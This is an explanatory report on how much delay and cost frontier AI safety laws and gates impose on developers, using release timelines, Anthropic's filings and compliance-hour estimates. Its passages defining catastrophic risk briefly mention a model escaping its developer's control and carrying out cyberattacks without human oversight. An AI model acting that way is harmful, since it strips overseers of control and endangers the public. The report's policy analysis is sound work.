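# How Much Delay Frontier AI Safety Rules Impose on Development

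## What would it mean for a safety rule to delay AI development?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, like those that run ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Safety rules for these models now include laws in California, New York and Illinois, the European Union's AI Act, orders and requests from the US government, and the companies' own policies. Most of the rules are meant to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or escaping its developer's control.

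People disagree about how much such rules slow AI development. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a post on the blog Out of Control opposing government approval of new models, warned that a single late model could hold back the whole economy. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the laws then under debate would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and he considered the slowdown trivial. Both could be right, because the warning concerns a licence that a developer would need before release, while Alexander was estimating the cost of laws that mostly require documents and tests. "Delay" can also mean that a finished model arrives late or that the next one does, and one can happen without the other because of how companies make these models.

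### The life of a frontier model

A developer first decides how large a model to train and secures the chips, data centres and electricity, often long before it needs them. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Further training then makes the model usable. Much of it is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the research around these runs as one long process in which staff come up with improvements, write tests to judge them, build the software to try them at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add whatever works to the main run. A failure at any point can delay the rest.

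Internal deployment, the developer's use of a new model within the company, often starts well before the public hears of the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development because the model is already doing useful work, though only for its developer. Staff often get a version with fewer safeguards, and the model may have permission to write experimental code or launch training runs. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of labour from AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) for every working day of human labour.

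Pre-deployment testing looks for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The developer does most of it, sometimes with a government institute such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or with a private outside body. The developer then gives a chosen group of customers early access in a limited preview. Before the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, the software company bolt.new ran the model through its own automated tests and had a shared file of findings by the end of the first day. At general release, any paying customer can use the model. The gap between preview and general release can be short. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying users would get access within days.

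The stages of development overlap. Testing runs alongside training, and Microsoft AI (2026) reported that its staff attacked MAI-Thinking-1 throughout development to find weaknesses before release. Internal deployment overlaps with testing and with the preview. Anthropic gave staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a check described in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) that it published in April. Work on the next model overlaps with nearly every stage, since one team can plan or pretrain it while another prepares the current model for sale.

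Some steps in development have to wait for others. A model must be pretrained before it can be trained further, and the last safety tests need something close to the final version. Project planners call the longest such chain the critical path, and a day lost on any step in it delays the whole project by a day. Suppose the final tests take ten days while the sales and engineering teams need thirty days to prepare for launch. If both start at the same time, the tests cause no delay, and would cause none at twenty days either. At forty days they would push the launch back by ten. The delay a test causes therefore depends on what other work is under way as well as on the test's length.

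### Release delay, development delay and compliance cost

Release delay is how much later a finished model reaches the public than it would without the rule. Development delay is how much later the developer trains or finishes its next, more capable model than it would without the rule. Compliance cost is the staff time, fees and computing that a developer spends on meeting the rule beyond what it would have spent anyway. Excluding what it would have spent anyway matters because the big developers were testing and monitoring their models before any law required it.

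A hypothetical timeline illustrates the differences. A developer starts training model A on day 0, finishes on day 150 and puts A on general release on day 190. The developer starts training the successor, B, on day 160 and finishes on day 310.

| Rule | A's general release | End of B's training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | day 190 | day 310 | none |
| The developer must publish a safety plan, which staff write alongside other work | day 190 | day 310 | compliance cost only |
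| A finished model must wait 30 days before release | day 220 | day 310 | release delay of 30 days |
| Training of B may not start until 30 days after the planned date | day 190 | day 340 | development delay of 30 days |

In the third row, the public waits an extra month for A, but the team building B keeps working and can use A internally. The developer loses a month of sales, which is separate from compliance cost. In the last row, A is released on time, and customers notice the delay only when B comes out a month late.

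In practice, the effects in the table can cause one another. Delaying A's release can delay B's development if A's revenue pays for B's chips, or if B's designers need to see how customers use A. Compliance costs can also cause delay. Alexander estimated these costs at a thousandth of the cost of training. He added the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, which he guessed at $5 million and $15 million a year, rounded up to $25 million for a large company, and compared that with a training cost of $25 billion or more. People he asked at AI companies suggested ten times as much, because most of the burden would lie in complexity, personnel and delay. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* makes the same point much more forcefully. It says Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but strains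 the business far more than its 2.5% share of staff suggests. The post doesn't measure that strain, so the example shows only that the burden could exceed what a budget suggests. Still, it is a fair reason not to infer the length of a delay from spending alone.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 is about as close as a real case comes to separating a rule's effect on one model from its effect on a company's research as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI tightened security restrictions on its Astra model after early evidence of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, according to OpenAI, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models used about 85% of the computing this freed. Slowing work on one model therefore did not slow the company's research equally. But the figures cover only one week, come from the company itself, and measure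 chip use, not progress. Work on a weaker model may be worth much less than work on the strongest one.

### Why the length of the delay matters

The argument about delay owes much to the history of drug regulation. The economist Alex Tabarrok has long argued that people who would have lived had a good drug come sooner lie in an "invisible graveyard". In *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that because nobody sees these people, the decision tilts towards waiting. Officials are blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. His argument builds on Peltzman (1973), *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, which studied the 1962 amendments to US drug law. The amendments required manufacturers to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision.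 The number of wholly new drugs fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. He left the effects on drug safety out of that paper, and he counted drugs that never came as well as drugs that came late.

Critics of AI rules took up this argument in earnest in 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government was considering requiring proof of safety before advanced models are released, as with drugs. Out of Control replied that AI can flag rare diseases or speed up drug discovery, and that models have a commercial life of 10–15 months, so a slow approval process would do great damage. The reasoning is sound, but its force depends entirely on the length of the wait, so anyone estimating the deaths a delay causes first needs to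 know how long it lasts. The post's leading example is propranolol, a heart drug that reached American patients three years after Europeans. A wait that long would outlast any frontier model's commercial life. A 30-day wait would use up between a fifteenth and a tenth of it, and customers would still have the previous model in the meantime. Tabarrok grants that delay does less harm where the substitutes work.

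### Four kinds of rule

The kind of delay a rule can cause depends largely on the stage of a model's life at which it applies. Documentation rules require a developer to publish documents or send them to a regulator, such as safety plans, summaries of test results and incident reports. The California and New York laws are mostly documentation rules, and so is much of the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists all three as requiring non-public reports on internal AI use. Documentation rules ordinarily add compliance costs, and they delay a release only if a document that must be finished beforehand is not ready.

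Release gates keep a finished model from the public until the developer meets a condition, such as passing a test, waiting a set period or getting an official's consent. The strictest version is approval regulation, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell) defines as a licence that depends wholly or partly on a required minimum of experiments. The paper doubts that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI. A release gate can also exist without a statute. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the US government's restrictions on two models in June 2026 worked as a disguised licensing system, and a worse one than the FDA's, because no one had published what would make a model safe enough.

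Internal-use gates restrict when a company's own staff can use a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one at Anthropic, a new 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before its agents are used more widely inside the company. Governments have mostly not regulated this stage, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found almost no governance of it. California and New York require summaries of internal use, but this requirement doesn't delay that use. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of release because the models a company uses internally today affect what it can sell later and when. A long internal-use gate could therefore slow development of the next model without customers noticing.

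Training gates set conditions for starting or continuing to train a model. Of the four kinds, they bear most directly on development delay. Company policies contain them, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the conditions for halting development separately from those for halting deployment. Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, have proposed a public version, a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely "and potentially to develop it as well". A policy can be both a training gate and a release gate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, under the company's policy, a model with critical hacking ability needs stronger safeguards both during development and before release.

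### The missing comparison

The delay a rule causes is the time between the date an AI model would have appeared without the rule and the date it did appear. Nobody can observe the first date. Peltzman had the same problem with new drugs and used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened. He related the yearly number of new drugs before 1963 to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs, then projected the relation forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, some 25 more than arrived. As a check, he looked at Britain, which the American law did not cover. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

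Even that careful study rests on an equation he fitted to 15 yearly observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which he attributed to market conditions. If his equation is wrong, the later fall may have had similar causes. Britain was an imperfect comparison too, because most of its new drugs came from firms that also sold in America and had the American law in mind.

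There is much less evidence for frontier AI. Each developer has released only a few generations of models, budgets and methods change between generations, and the main companies sell in both America and Europe, so there is no unaffected country to use as a comparison. The remaining evidence is largely testimony from people with a stake in the answer. A developer lobbying against a bill has reason to stress the burden, but the same developer may describe a delay caused by engineering problems as caution, or play down a disruption to investors. Critics of regulation benefit from high estimates and supporters from low ones. Alexander, who counts himself among the supporters, got his 1% from informal conversations. Outsiders can seldom check these claims because, as Kwon and Casper point out, they learn what happens inside the companies only when the companies choose to disclose it.

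The strongest evidence comes from intervals with known start and end dates, such as a waiting period set by law, a restriction that officials imposed and later lifted, or a pause that a company announced and then ended. The length of such an interval is only a rough upper limit on the delay, because some other work would have continued anyway, and it may not include the days a team loses in restarting.

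## How much do frontier developers spend, and how often do they release models?

The burden of a 30-day wait or a $10 million compliance bill depends on how much a developer earns, spends and releases over the same period. Outsiders had to guess at most of this until late 2026, when Anthropic had to publish its accounts to prepare for a public share sale. It filed a prospectus on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

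### Revenue, cash and computing

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. In 2026 it took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. These interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) explained that about $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge that grew with Anthropic's valuation. Investors held notes that convert into shares, and the notes became a larger liability as the shares rose in value. The operating result, which excludes that charge, was a profit of $974 million in the second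 quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than computing it books years ahead, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, part of which went to existing shareholders, and a private placement raised $26 billion more. Operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, so the September cash alone would have covered more than seven such quarters with no revenue. Delaying a release by a few weeks is therefore unlikely to leave Anthropic short of money for its next model,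 though the risk would be greater for a developer with smaller reserves.

By 10 November Anthropic had signed purchases and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for chips and data centres. Of this, $70.7 billion, or about $194 million a day, is due in the year to September 2027. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* printed the payment schedule from the 2 November filing, which covers a slightly smaller sum and suggests that roughly half the total is due before the end of 2030. Anthropic owes much of the total whether or not it uses the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* found that the Amazon and Google contracts require minimum payments unless the supplier breaches the contract, while Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. A rule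 that delays a release therefore saves the developer almost nothing on chips, though Anthropic can still use them for research or to run older models.

Few outsiders know what a single training run costs, but Anthropic's prospectus sets an upper limit for its own runs. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimated that free use of Claude took at most another $0.64 billion. That leaves between $5.93 billion and about $6.6 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, so no single run can have used more than about $6.6 billion of computing in those six months.

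Anthropic was spending about $12 billion a year on training, research and internal use in early 2026, roughly half the training cost that Scott Alexander assumed. His estimate of $25 million a year for compliance is about 0.2% of that spending, and his 1% figure becomes about 2%. Both shares will shrink if research budgets keep growing as they have.

OpenAI has published nothing comparable. It filed its prospectus confidentially, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would not list its shares in 2026. In August, Fortune (2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and warned that OpenAI and Anthropic might calculate this figure differently. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its figure. Google is even harder to compare, because Gemini is one product line of a company that earns most of its money elsewhere.

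### How often new models appear

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. If a rule held back a new model for 30 days when it would otherwise have taken the lead, and its rivals carried on, the delay would equal about 60% of the typical time in the lead.

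The table gives the main 2026 releases that bear on the dates in later sections.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Model | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | point release |
| June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | new generation; Anthropic suspended access in June and restored it in early July |
| June | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | new generation |
| July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | new generation |
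| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | point release |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | new generation, at first for a limited set of organisations |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | point release |
| 30 September | Google | Gemini 4 Argon | new generation, announced with restricted access |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | point release; Mythos for vetted organisations only |

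The months for Anthropic's summer models come from Hindustan Times. OpenAI and Google also released smaller models during the year, so the rows don't show whether Anthropic releases models faster than they do. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, then 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and reached 5.5 in September, a little over seven months after 4.6. Fable 5.2 came ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

A new generation usually gets a new whole number and a point release gets a decimal, but companies choose these numbers, and no outside standard ties them to a new round of pretraining. The benefit to customers can vary a lot. Anthropic promoted Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two variants of one underlying model, for their lower cost and higher speed. It had already said that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. Delaying releases like these mostly means that customers pay more for work they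 can already get done, whereas delaying a new generation may mean that some work can't be done at all.

If Anthropic released five models in a year and had to wait 30 days before each release, the whole schedule would move back by 30 days, not 150, provided that the teams building later models kept working during the waits. The delays would add up only if each model had to wait for the previous one to go on sale.

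### How far apart the rivals are

According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies from one another, and that their lead over the major Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He was explaining Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That may have biased his estimate, since the delay looks like a bigger sacrifice if the gaps between companies are small.

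Epoch AI made a narrower comparison and found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this finding is somewhat at odds with Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months. The two may differ because Epoch compared the test scores of released models, while Amodei compared companies and may have been considering unreleased work or skills that tests miss. Neither estimate is precise enough to distinguish a four-month lead from an eight-month one.

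These figures still give a sense of scale. Seven days is about 6% of a four-month lead, and 30 days is about a quarter of it. A delay shortens the lead by that much only if the rival isn't delayed too. A rule that applies equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would leave the gaps between them about the same, and they would lose ground only to developers the rule doesn't cover.

### What a week of delay costs

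Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $65 billion at the end of July 2026. A run rate projects a year's revenue from current sales, typically by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's works out to about $1.25 billion a week, or $178 million a day, which is close to the $184 million a day it recorded for July to September. Ehsan (2026) reported a newer run rate of $81 billion, or $222 million a day.

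A company that releases a finished model a week late loses less than $1.25 billion, mainly because subscribers keep paying and businesses keep using its older models. A shortage of computing reduces the loss further. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had available. In that situation, a new model runs on chips that were already bringing in revenue, so the company gains only to the extent that the new model brings in more per chip.

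A new model can lower revenue at first. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts on new versions, together with contract discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The cuts presumably brought in extra business, since total revenue still rose by 47%. Delaying a model that is cheaper to run also keeps the developer from serving customers it doesn't currently have the capacity for.

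Anthropic's recent growth allows a rough estimate of the revenue lost to a delayed release. Its run rate rose by about 25% between the July figure and the one in its November filing, a period in which it released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Suppose that new models caused the whole rise, and that a delayed model would have added 25% to sales from its first day. Each week of delay would then lose a quarter of a week's revenue, or about $310 million. This assumption favors critics of delay, because some of the growth must have come from new customers for existing models and from extra chips. If new models caused only a fifth of the rise, the loss is 5% of a week's revenue, or about $60 million. The one-fifth is a judgement, and only Anthropic has the data to measure the actual share.

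So a week's release delay plausibly costs a developer of this size between $60 million and $310 million in sales, or between eight hours and just under two days of revenue. The lost profit is smaller, about $40 million to $200 million, because Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic keeps about 66 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At the same rate, a 30-day delay would cost roughly $270 million to $1.3 billion in sales.

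The range leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, which can often move their work without cancelling anything. If a delay cost the company 2% of its sales for a year, the loss would be $1.3 billion, more than a week's revenue. A one-week delay seems unlikely to cause that loss while the older model is still competitive, but a one-month delay might if a rival had just released something much better.

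Anthropic's third quarter may show how strongly customers react when a developer's models fall behind. Growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, linked the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He wrote that customers disliked several Opus versions and that GPT-6 Astra was impressive. If he is right, falling behind for a few months reduced Anthropic's growth considerably, though sales still rose by more than $5 billion from the previous quarter. But he also mentioned claims that summer is a slow season, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* left open whether demand for Anthropic's products was nearing saturation. We can't tell these causes apart from one quarter of data.

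Alexander's figure for compliance costs, $25 million a year, equals about three and a half hours of sales at a $65 billion annual run rate. Even the low estimate of what a one-week delay costs is more than twice that $25 million. A law that requires little spending on staff and fees could still be expensive if it delays one important release by a few days.

### Delays that no rule causes

Developers often miss their own release dates. In February 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had run out of graphics processors, the chips that run its models, and would give GPT-4.5 to subscribers on its most expensive plan first and to the next group a week later. The shortage delayed access for most paying users by about as long as the shorter holds that critics of safety rules complain about.

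GPT-5 was delayed for longer. In February 2025, Altman said OpenAI would fold its o3 model into GPT-5 instead of releasing o3 separately. In April he reversed this, saying that o3 would be released separately and GPT-5 would follow in a few months. He explained that OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, had found it harder than expected to combine everything smoothly, and wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. GPT-5 came out in August. The first of these reasons shows that a company can choose a later release date because waiting improves the product.

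Poor results can also stop a release. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify the launch. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026. Weak results may have been the reason, but so may a shortage of chips or caution, so the cancellation shouldn't be counted as ordinary slippage unless the reason is known.

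Computing shortages remain a likely cause of further slips. Anthropic usually buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it warned in its November filing that some suppliers might fail to raise the money for the chips they promised. The $5.0 billion it spent on short-notice computing in the third quarter shows how much it will pay to avoid running short.

Ordinary delays make a rule's effect harder to see. They sometimes also make it smaller, since a safety test that runs while a model is waiting for chips doesn't delay the release. A developer that blames a rule for a late release therefore needs to show that the model was otherwise ready, and a launch date announced months earlier doesn't prove that.

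## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws cost a developer?

Three US states have passed safety laws for frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. A few of its duties begin in January 2027, and most begin a year later.

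The available estimates suggest that the paperwork would occupy one or two employees at a large developer, a tiny cost for a company with billions in revenue. Those estimates are rough, and none includes the cost of outside audits in Illinois. As for delay, a developer can release a model on the same day it publishes the report these laws require. Most of the other duties follow schedules that don't depend on model releases.

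### Who has to comply

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up controlled by a technology giant can therefore face these duties even if its own sales are small.

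The laws apply to any developer whose models are available in the three states, wherever it is based. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reported that the three states have about 20% of the US population and that lawmakers estimate they make up about 40% of the country's AI market. Few developers would give up that much business to avoid the paperwork.

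Under SB 53, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold has much less to do. It must publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protect employees who raise concerns. The report needs only seven items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The fines in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) apply only to large frontier developers.

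### The duties one by one

| Duty | California (from January 2026) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (mostly from January 2028) | Must a release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Publish it | Publish it, maintain it, review it yearly | Only if the framework sets a condition for release |
| Transparency report | By the day of release | Required for new models | By the day of release | Until the report is ready |
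| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | No |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | No |

A safety framework explains how a developer will find and limit catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's danger thresholds, its use of outside testers, the security of its unreleased models and the risks of internal use. A developer writes the framework once and then revises it,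 so writing it should not delay any release after the first.

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, which turns the company's promises into legal duties. A developer that has promised stronger safeguards for dangerous models, as OpenAI has, may have to hold a finished model until those safeguards are ready. This is the most likely way for SB 53 to cause a long release delay.

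The developer can still change its promise. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change, so it could relax a condition, release the model and explain why a few weeks later. Any delay the law adds therefore comes from the threat of a fine and the need to explain the change publicly. The size of that delay depends on whether the company would have kept its promise anyway, which outsiders can't observe.

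The transparency report is the only document a developer must have ready for each release. A large developer has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. California requires publication "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and a system card that contains the required information is enough. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the same timing in Illinois. Developers that already publish a system card at launch have little to add.

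Even a developer that starts from nothing would usually lose a few days at most. Staff can write most of the report early, because the intended uses and the description of the tests don't depend on the final results. The last few days of writing delay the launch only if the sales and engineering teams are ready before the report is finished.

SB 53 requires the report by the time a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A limited preview can therefore trigger the duty before general release if the chosen customers are using the model in their work. Giving a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment. The developer also decides, in its framework, which changes to an existing model are large enough to need a new report. This discretion matters for companies that issue a point release every few weeks.

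Internal deployment doesn't trigger the report. A large developer must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. An older California law also requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they release a generative AI system to the public. They can prepare this documentation during training.

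Developers file incident reports after something has gone wrong, so the reports take staff time at an awkward moment but don't directly delay a release. A developer that had to report one incident in all three states would in practice work to the 72-hour deadline, so California's 15 days would help it little. It would also have to file with different agencies. In Illinois, for instance, the report goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general.

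The main addition in Illinois is a yearly audit. From 2028, an independent firm must check whether a large developer is following its framework, and the developer must publish a redacted summary. The audit follows a yearly schedule, so a developer can put a model on sale while an audit is under way. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the debate that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Mondaq and National Law Review both describe the Illinois audit rule as the first of its kind. WTOP News reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, which appears to conflict with those accounts.

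The remaining duties are administrative. California requires a large developer to run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who raised a concern, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years. From January 2027, Illinois also requires a yearly statement of ownership, contact details and fees.

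Penalties are small for the companies involved. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can seek the fines. California employees who work on these risks can also sue a developer that silences them or retaliates against them for reporting a danger, and the court can order the company to stop and award their legal fees. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. A developer weighing only the fine against the revenue from an important launch would not delay it by even a day, so the pressure to comply must come mostly from reputation and other legal exposure.

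### Two estimates in hours

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) is one of the few direct attempts to measure the burden of a state frontier law. Will Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, asked leading language models to read the RAISE bill as it stood in June 2025 and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart concluded that a company would need roughly one full-time employee at first. At 2,080 working hours a year, the first-year range is equivalent to about half to one and a third full-time employees.

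The other estimate comes from the US Commerce Department, for a federal rule it proposed in 2024. Developers of advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters would have reported to the department every quarter and answered follow-up questions within 30 days. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered, and it thought there would be between zero and 15 of them. That is an average of about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. The rule was not yet final when President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025.

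California's official assessment of its new privacy rules valued a lawyer's time at $100.61 an hour, which is reasonable for staff on a payroll but far too low for a leading outside law firm. The table converts hours into dollars at both that rate and a fee of $1,000 an hour, and compares the results with $500 million, the revenue at which a company becomes a large frontier developer.

| Estimate | Hours | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $1,000 an hour | Share of $500 million |
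|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE bill, first year, low | 1,070 | $108,000 | $1.07 million | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| RAISE bill, first year, high | 2,810 | $283,000 | $2.81 million | 0.06% to 0.6% |
| RAISE bill, later years, low | 280 | $28,000 | $280,000 | 0.006% to 0.06% |
| RAISE bill, later years, high | 1,600 | $161,000 | $1.6 million | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Federal reporting rule, 15 companies | 333 | $33,500 | $333,000 | 0.007% to 0.07% |

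Rinehart's highest figure, $2.81 million, is about 22 minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter sales and about a ninth of the $25 million a year that Scott Alexander guessed. The two figures cover different work, because Alexander started from the budgets of organisations that test models, while Rinehart counted hours of compliance work. For a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, Alexander's figure would be 5% of sales.

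### How far to trust the estimates

Rinehart took the wide range of answers to mean that the law's cost would be unpredictable, but the method could explain the range just as well. Without a company's payroll or timesheets, a language model's estimate depends on assumptions about the company, and those will differ between models. Nobody has compared the answers with the hours a real developer spent. Any large developer could now make that comparison possible by publishing the hours it spent complying with SB 53 in 2026.

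An earlier exercise by Rinehart shows the difficulty. He asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the cost of California's privacy rules, for which the state had published its own figures. Two estimated that the risk assessments would cost about ten times as much over ten years as the state had projected. Officials may have underestimated the work, or the chatbots may have overestimated it, and the comparison doesn't show which.

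The RAISE figures probably overstate the burden of compliance because the models' estimates of the hours needed to comply include work that a developer would have done without the law. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers were already writing and publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The figures probably also understate the burden because they count only staff hours, leaving out auditors' fees, the computing used for extra tests and the time lost if a launch waits for a signature.

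The federal estimate has a different weakness, because it came from the agency that wanted the rule. Three business groups with an interest in a high figure, the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. Peko Wan, who runs the shop payments company Pundi X, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At $100.61 an hour, her lower figure would buy about 5,700 hours, more than the department expected from all the companies together. But she had no obvious experience of reporting on frontier models.

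Past estimates of this kind justify some scepticism, but they don't show whether to adjust the figures up or down. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork. It found that 76 had not converted the hours into dollars, one had understated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

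Even a tenfold error would change little for the biggest companies. If the true first-year burden were 28,100 hours at $1,000 each, it would cost about $28 million, or roughly four hours of Anthropic's third-quarter sales. That would be 5.6% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, so the uncertainty matters mainly for developers near it.

### The bill that Rinehart costed is not the law

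New York changed the RAISE Act substantially after June 2025. The bill that the language models read covered developers of models that cost $100 million or more to train, and it extended to other models built on them. It required regular third-party audits and testing procedures. It also barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk, which would have held up those releases with no fixed time limit.

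New York's amended law largely follows California's, which requires no outside audit and has no ban of that kind. It replaces the training-cost test with the 10^26 threshold and puts the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A new estimate by the same method would probably be lower for New York, but the Illinois audits would add back some of the cost.

The penalties fell too. Rinehart described fines of 5% of computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones, which would be $5 million and $15 million for a model that cost $100 million. The first fine for a $1 billion training run would have been $50 million. New York's final law caps the fine for a repeat violation at $3 million, regardless of the model's size.

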